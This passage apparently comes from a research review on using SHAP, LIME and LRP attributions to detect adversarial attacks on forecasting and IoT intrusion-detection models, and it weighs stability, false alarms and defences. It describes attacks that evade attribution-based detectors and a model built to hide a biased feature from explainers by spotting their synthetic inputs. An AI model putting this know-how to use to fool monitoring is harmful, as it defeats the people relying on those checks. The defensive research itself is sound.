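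Above all, the test should include real market shocks. In a linear forecaster that takes daily price changes as input, each attribution is proportional to the change. If a share usually moves by 1% and then falls by 8%, the attribution for that day is eight times its usual size, even without an attack. An attack that adds 0.5 percentage points shifts the attribution by only half its usual size. Dividing the attributions by recent volatility would help, but less so at the start of a crash, when recent volatility is still low.

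An average false alarm rate can hide this problem. A detector with an overall rate of 5% could have a rate of 1% on the calmest 90% of days and 41% on the rest. Researchers should therefore report the rate separately for crashes, earnings announcements and other sudden moves, using events from after the training period. They would need many such events, because a detector that raised no false alarms in 50 independent shocks could still have an underlying rate as high as 6%. A false alarm during a shock could halt trading or discard a correct forecast when a trader most needs one.

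## How explanations behave under attack

Explanation-based detection works only if an attack changes the attributions. But an analyst who uses the same attributions to investigate an alarm wants them to stay stable when someone slightly alters the input. If SHAP is more stable than LIME, that can therefore help the analyst but make attacks harder to detect.

Stability can mean that explanations change little between repeated runs, or that they change little under attack. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024), in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, explained the same vehicle data several times and found that SHAP's top features usually changed less from run to run than LIME's. This repeatability is useful, but if an attack barely changes a method's scores, a detector can't use them to find it.

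An analyst needs attribution scores that stay stable only under input changes that don't affect the model's decision. If an attack makes the model label an intrusion as normal traffic, a faithful explanation of the new label has to differ from the explanation of the old one.

### Separating the attack from sampling noise

Because Kernel SHAP and LIME sample at random, some of the movement between a clean input and its attacked version has nothing to do with the attack. Suppose each run returns the true score plus an independent random error with variance σ², and the attack shifts the true score by s. The average squared difference between a clean run and an attacked run is then

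E[(φ(x′) − φ(x))²] = s² + 2σ²

Two runs on the clean input differ by 2σ². If s and σ are both 0.1, the attacked pair differs by 0.03 and the clean pair by 0.02, so two thirds of the apparent effect of the attack is noise. Averaging ten runs for each input reduces these differences to 0.012 and 0.002, but takes ten times as much computation. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, but doesn't remove the error, because another seed would give different scores.

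Alqahtani, Alakeel and Abuhaimed (2026) measured this noise for LIME in *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*. They ran LIME ten times on each of 200 unattacked test records and compared the seven top-ranked features from every pair of runs. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last two columns of the table show how many shared features each similarity corresponds to and how many two random lists would share.

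| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Shared features out of 7 (approximate) | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | 0.528 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.364 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| TON_IoT | 0.214 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

On TON_IoT, two explanations of the same record shared only about a third of their top features. A detector that treated low overlap as a sign of attack would flag much of the normal traffic.

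LIME's lists still contained features that affected the prediction. When Alqahtani and colleagues replaced LIME's top features with their median values, the predicted probability fell by 0.46–0.71, compared with 0.07–0.14 for random features. Many traffic features nearly duplicate each other, such as packet count and byte count, so LIME may pick one in the first run and the other in the next. Its linear model also fitted poorly, explaining only 17% to 21% of the variation in the sampled outputs.

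The figures come from single traffic records classified by a combination of decision trees, so they may not apply to windows of a time series. Grouping related inputs before explaining them, as some methods do with time steps, might make the lists more stable.

### SHAP and LIME after DeepFool

Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared Kernel SHAP and LIME before and after an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a model's decision. For a linear score f(x) with weights w, that change is

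δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient in place of w and repeats the step until the decision changes. In the linear alarm model from earlier, with a score of 0.6 and weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), it changes the readings by about −0.22, 0.11, −0.05 and 0.05. The score drops to 0, which silences the alarm. The drift is 0.15, less than the 0.2 that FGSM caused, and the top two readings stay the same.

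Munilla and Khammas used three public datasets of traffic from connected devices. BoT-IoT comes from simulated household devices, N-BaIoT from nine commercial devices infected with real botnet software, and Edge-IIoT from more than ten types of sensor. For each dataset, they explained 100 random test records before and after the attack and measured the share of the ten top-ranked features that stayed in the top ten. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random lists.

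| Dataset | Number of features | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.319 | 0.431 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.450 | 0.851 | 0.53 |

LIME's lists were steadier on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the finding of Nazat and colleagues, who measured repeatability on unattacked data.

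BoT-IoT has only 19 features, so two random lists of ten would share more than half their entries on average. SHAP's overlap of 0.450 is below that, so the attack must have pushed previously important features off the list. One possible cause is that features were ranked by signed scores, since the paper's formulas do not mention absolute values. In such a ranking, features that supported the old class would fall to the bottom once the predicted class changed. Much of the change in SHAP's list would then reflect the changed prediction, which anyone with both versions of the record could see without SHAP.

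LIME's explanations changed little under attack on BoT-IoT, which looks bad for detection. DeepFool changed the decisions of all three neural networks on at least 99% of the records, yet on average 8.5 of LIME's ten features stayed the same. This overlap ignores the signs of the features' effects, so LIME may have listed the same features with their effects reversed, which could correctly explain the new decisions. Alternatively, LIME may have been insensitive to the attack. Munilla and Khammas used the version for tabular data, which by default sorts each reading into one of four ranges. If they kept that setting, a small change that left a reading within its range would barely have affected the explanation.

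Some of the reported numbers need checking. LIME's average and margin of error are identical for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which may be a copying error. The figure captions mention 50 samples, but an average of 50 such overlaps would be a multiple of 0.002, and 0.799 is not, so 100 is probably right. DeepFool's success rate of 84% to 86% on Edge-IIoT also conflicts with the discussion of the overlaps, which describes class changes as infrequent. If few of the 100 records changed class, the high overlaps for Edge-IIoT reveal little about successful attacks.

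The study also lacks repeated runs on clean records, so we cannot tell how much of the change under attack is noise. Alqahtani and colleagues found that, on their version of the Edge-IIoT data, two LIME lists for the same unattacked record shared just over half their features, fewer than the clean and attacked records shared here. The two studies use different models, features and list lengths, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other.

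LIME did worse than SHAP in a second test. Munilla and Khammas added an artificial feature, unrelated to the task, before they trained the models. After a DeepFool attack, LIME ranked this feature at the top, while SHAP kept more of the original features. On N-BaIoT, they found LIME's explanations much less coherent than SHAP's. However, the evidence consists of example plots without scores. The test also does not check whether the model had learned to use the artificial feature, in which case LIME would be right to rank it highly.

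SHAP's top features for the clean record were also more often among those DeepFool later changed. This is encouraging for localisation, but the measure counts a single match as a success.

All of these inputs are single records. Even the LSTM in the study processes the features of one record in turn, as if they were a sequence. For actual time series, Löffler and colleagues found the opposite order, with LIME less robust to small input changes than Kernel SHAP and LRP. Whether SHAP or LIME is more stable therefore depends on the data, the settings and the kind of change.

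### LRP near a threshold

LRP has no sampling noise, but its scores can still change sharply after a small change in the input. For example, the single ReLU unit from earlier outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so if both readings are 0.51, the output is 0.02. Basic LRP gives each reading 0.51 (the bias accounts for the other −1), while SHAP with a baseline of zero gives each reading 0.01. Lowering both readings to 0.49 switches the unit off and sets all the scores to zero, a drift per reading of 0.51 for LRP and 0.01 for SHAP.

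A detector could benefit from this sensitivity, but harmless noise can also switch a unit on or off. Whether LRP separates attacks from noise depends on how often each switches units in the monitored network. Munilla and Khammas cite an earlier comparison of explanation methods for malware classifiers, which included LRP and found that many methods gave noisy, unstable attributions after very slight changes. Comparing LRP directly with their SHAP and LIME results would require running it on the same networks, before and after the same attacks.

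### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that uses attributions is still a function of the input. If φ(f, x) is the attribution vector for model f and input x, and h turns it into a suspicion score, then the whole detector is h(φ(f, x)). An attacker who knows all the parts can look for a change δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · h(φ(f, x + δ))

while keeping every reading within ε of its original value. Here t is the answer the attacker wants, L is the model's loss for that answer, and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. FGSM and PGD only optimise the first term.

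An attacker can differentiate LRP and GradientSHAP, at least approximately, so a version of PGD can optimise both terms. Kernel SHAP and LIME are harder to attack because their output varies randomly between runs, but the attacker can average over several runs or develop the attack on a faster method that gives similar scores.

The linear alarm model shows why tests with ordinary attacks overstate protection. Suppose the detector flags any drift above 0.18. It catches an FGSM attack with a step of 0.2, which produces a drift of 0.2. But a step of 0.15 is enough to bring the score down to 0 and silence the alarm, and the detector misses it because the drift is only 0.15. A test that used only the larger step would show 100% recall, even though an attacker could evade the detector with the smaller one.

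An attacker who has a copy of the detector can keep rerunning PGD from new random starts, without solving the full problem. If the detector catches 90% of PGD attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Attempts on the same input would not be fully independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but recall measured with one attack per input still overstates how well the detector resists repeated attempts.

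An attacker cannot change the model's output without also changing the SHAP values from those of the clean input. But a deployed detector can only compare the SHAP values with a profile for the predicted class. Genuine inputs of that class have similar SHAP totals, so the attacker can aim for SHAP values like theirs.

An attacker could also alter harmless inputs so that their attributions change while the predictions stay the same, causing so many false alarms that analysts stop checking the detector's alerts.

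### Manipulated explanations and models

*A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of research up to March 2024, distinguishes two ways to falsify an explanation. The attacker can alter the input so that the prediction stays about the same but the explanation changes. For example, an altered CT scan could get the same diagnosis but an explanation that highlights the wrong region, so that a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. The attacker can also alter the model so that it gives the same prediction for the same input but a different explanation.

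Pachl and colleagues found that most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. They also listed time series among the data types that researchers had not studied extensively. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) has since shown that an attacker can manipulate a time-series classifier's prediction and explanation together.

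The driving study by Nazat and colleagues is an earlier example of an altered model. One of its two datasets, VeReMi, contains simulated messages that give the positions and speeds of vehicles. The researchers built a biased model that relied on a single feature, such as a vehicle's x-coordinate. They built a second model that made the same predictions on real records but was designed to hide the biased feature from SHAP and LIME.

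The deception exploits the artificial copies of records that SHAP and LIME send to the model. The altered model includes a classifier that recognizes these copies. The model uses the biased feature for real records and an invented, irrelevant feature for the copies. SHAP and LIME therefore explain behavior that the model never shows in normal use.

On VeReMi, the invented feature usually ranked first for both SHAP and LIME, but the biased feature often came second or third, so a careful analyst might still have noticed it. On the other dataset, with ten features from vehicle sensors, SHAP gave a similar result, while LIME mostly resisted the attack over 100 repetitions. On VeReMi, SHAP began to fail when the altered model's F1-score for recognising copies passed 0.4, and LIME when it passed 0.6.

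This attack requires control of the model, which a dishonest supplier or employee might have but an intruder who can only falsify sensor readings would not. The data are again single records. The attack would not work on LRP, which sends no artificial copies to the model, though an insider could still retrain the network to give misleading relevance scores.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to combine several explanation methods so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. In the ReLU example, the attack barely changed SHAP's scores but changed LRP's a great deal. The tests by Munilla and Khammas also suggest that SHAP and LIME have different weaknesses. In the industrial tests, combined attributions located tampering better than single methods did, but those attackers were not trying to fool the attributions.

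Disagreement between explanation methods would be harder to use as a warning, because the methods disagree on clean data too. Alqahtani and colleagues compared the top 15 features from LIME and SHAP across each dataset. The two lists shared nine features on CICIoT2023, seven on Edge-IIoTset and only three on TON_IoT. Combining detectors can also raise more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 2% of clean inputs and a flag from either one triggers an alert, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 4%.

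Another proposal is to hide explanations from outsiders. Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity*, warn that attackers can study explanations to learn how a security system detects threats, then modify their malware to avoid detection. The linear alarm model is an extreme case. Its clean readings were (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), with SHAP values of (1.0, −0.4, 0.1, −0.1). Dividing each SHAP value by its reading gives the model's weights, 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, so a single explanation gives the attacker everything they need. An explanation of a deep network reveals less, but it still shows which inputs to target.

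Pachl and colleagues observe that most attacks on explanations require inside knowledge, which supports restricting access to the explanations. The support is indirect, since an attacker can train a substitute model and compute explanations for that instead. The restriction also does not protect against insiders, because operators need the explanations to do their work. A useful experiment would give the same attackers access to predictions alone and then to predictions with explanations, and compare how often they evade detection.

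Alshudukhi and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what an output reveals about the training data, and training models on attacked examples. Training on attacked examples can make the model harder to fool, but it also changes the attributions, so the defender would need a new profile of normal attributions. Differential privacy addresses a different threat, and noise in the attributions would make attacks harder to detect. A defender could add noise only to explanations that leave the organisation and give the detector the exact attributions.

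Nazat and colleagues' deception failed when the model could not distinguish artificial copies from real records. Replacing missing inputs with values drawn from real data should therefore make it harder for an altered model to hide a biased feature. For time series, this would mean replacing whole segments so that the copies have no sudden jumps.
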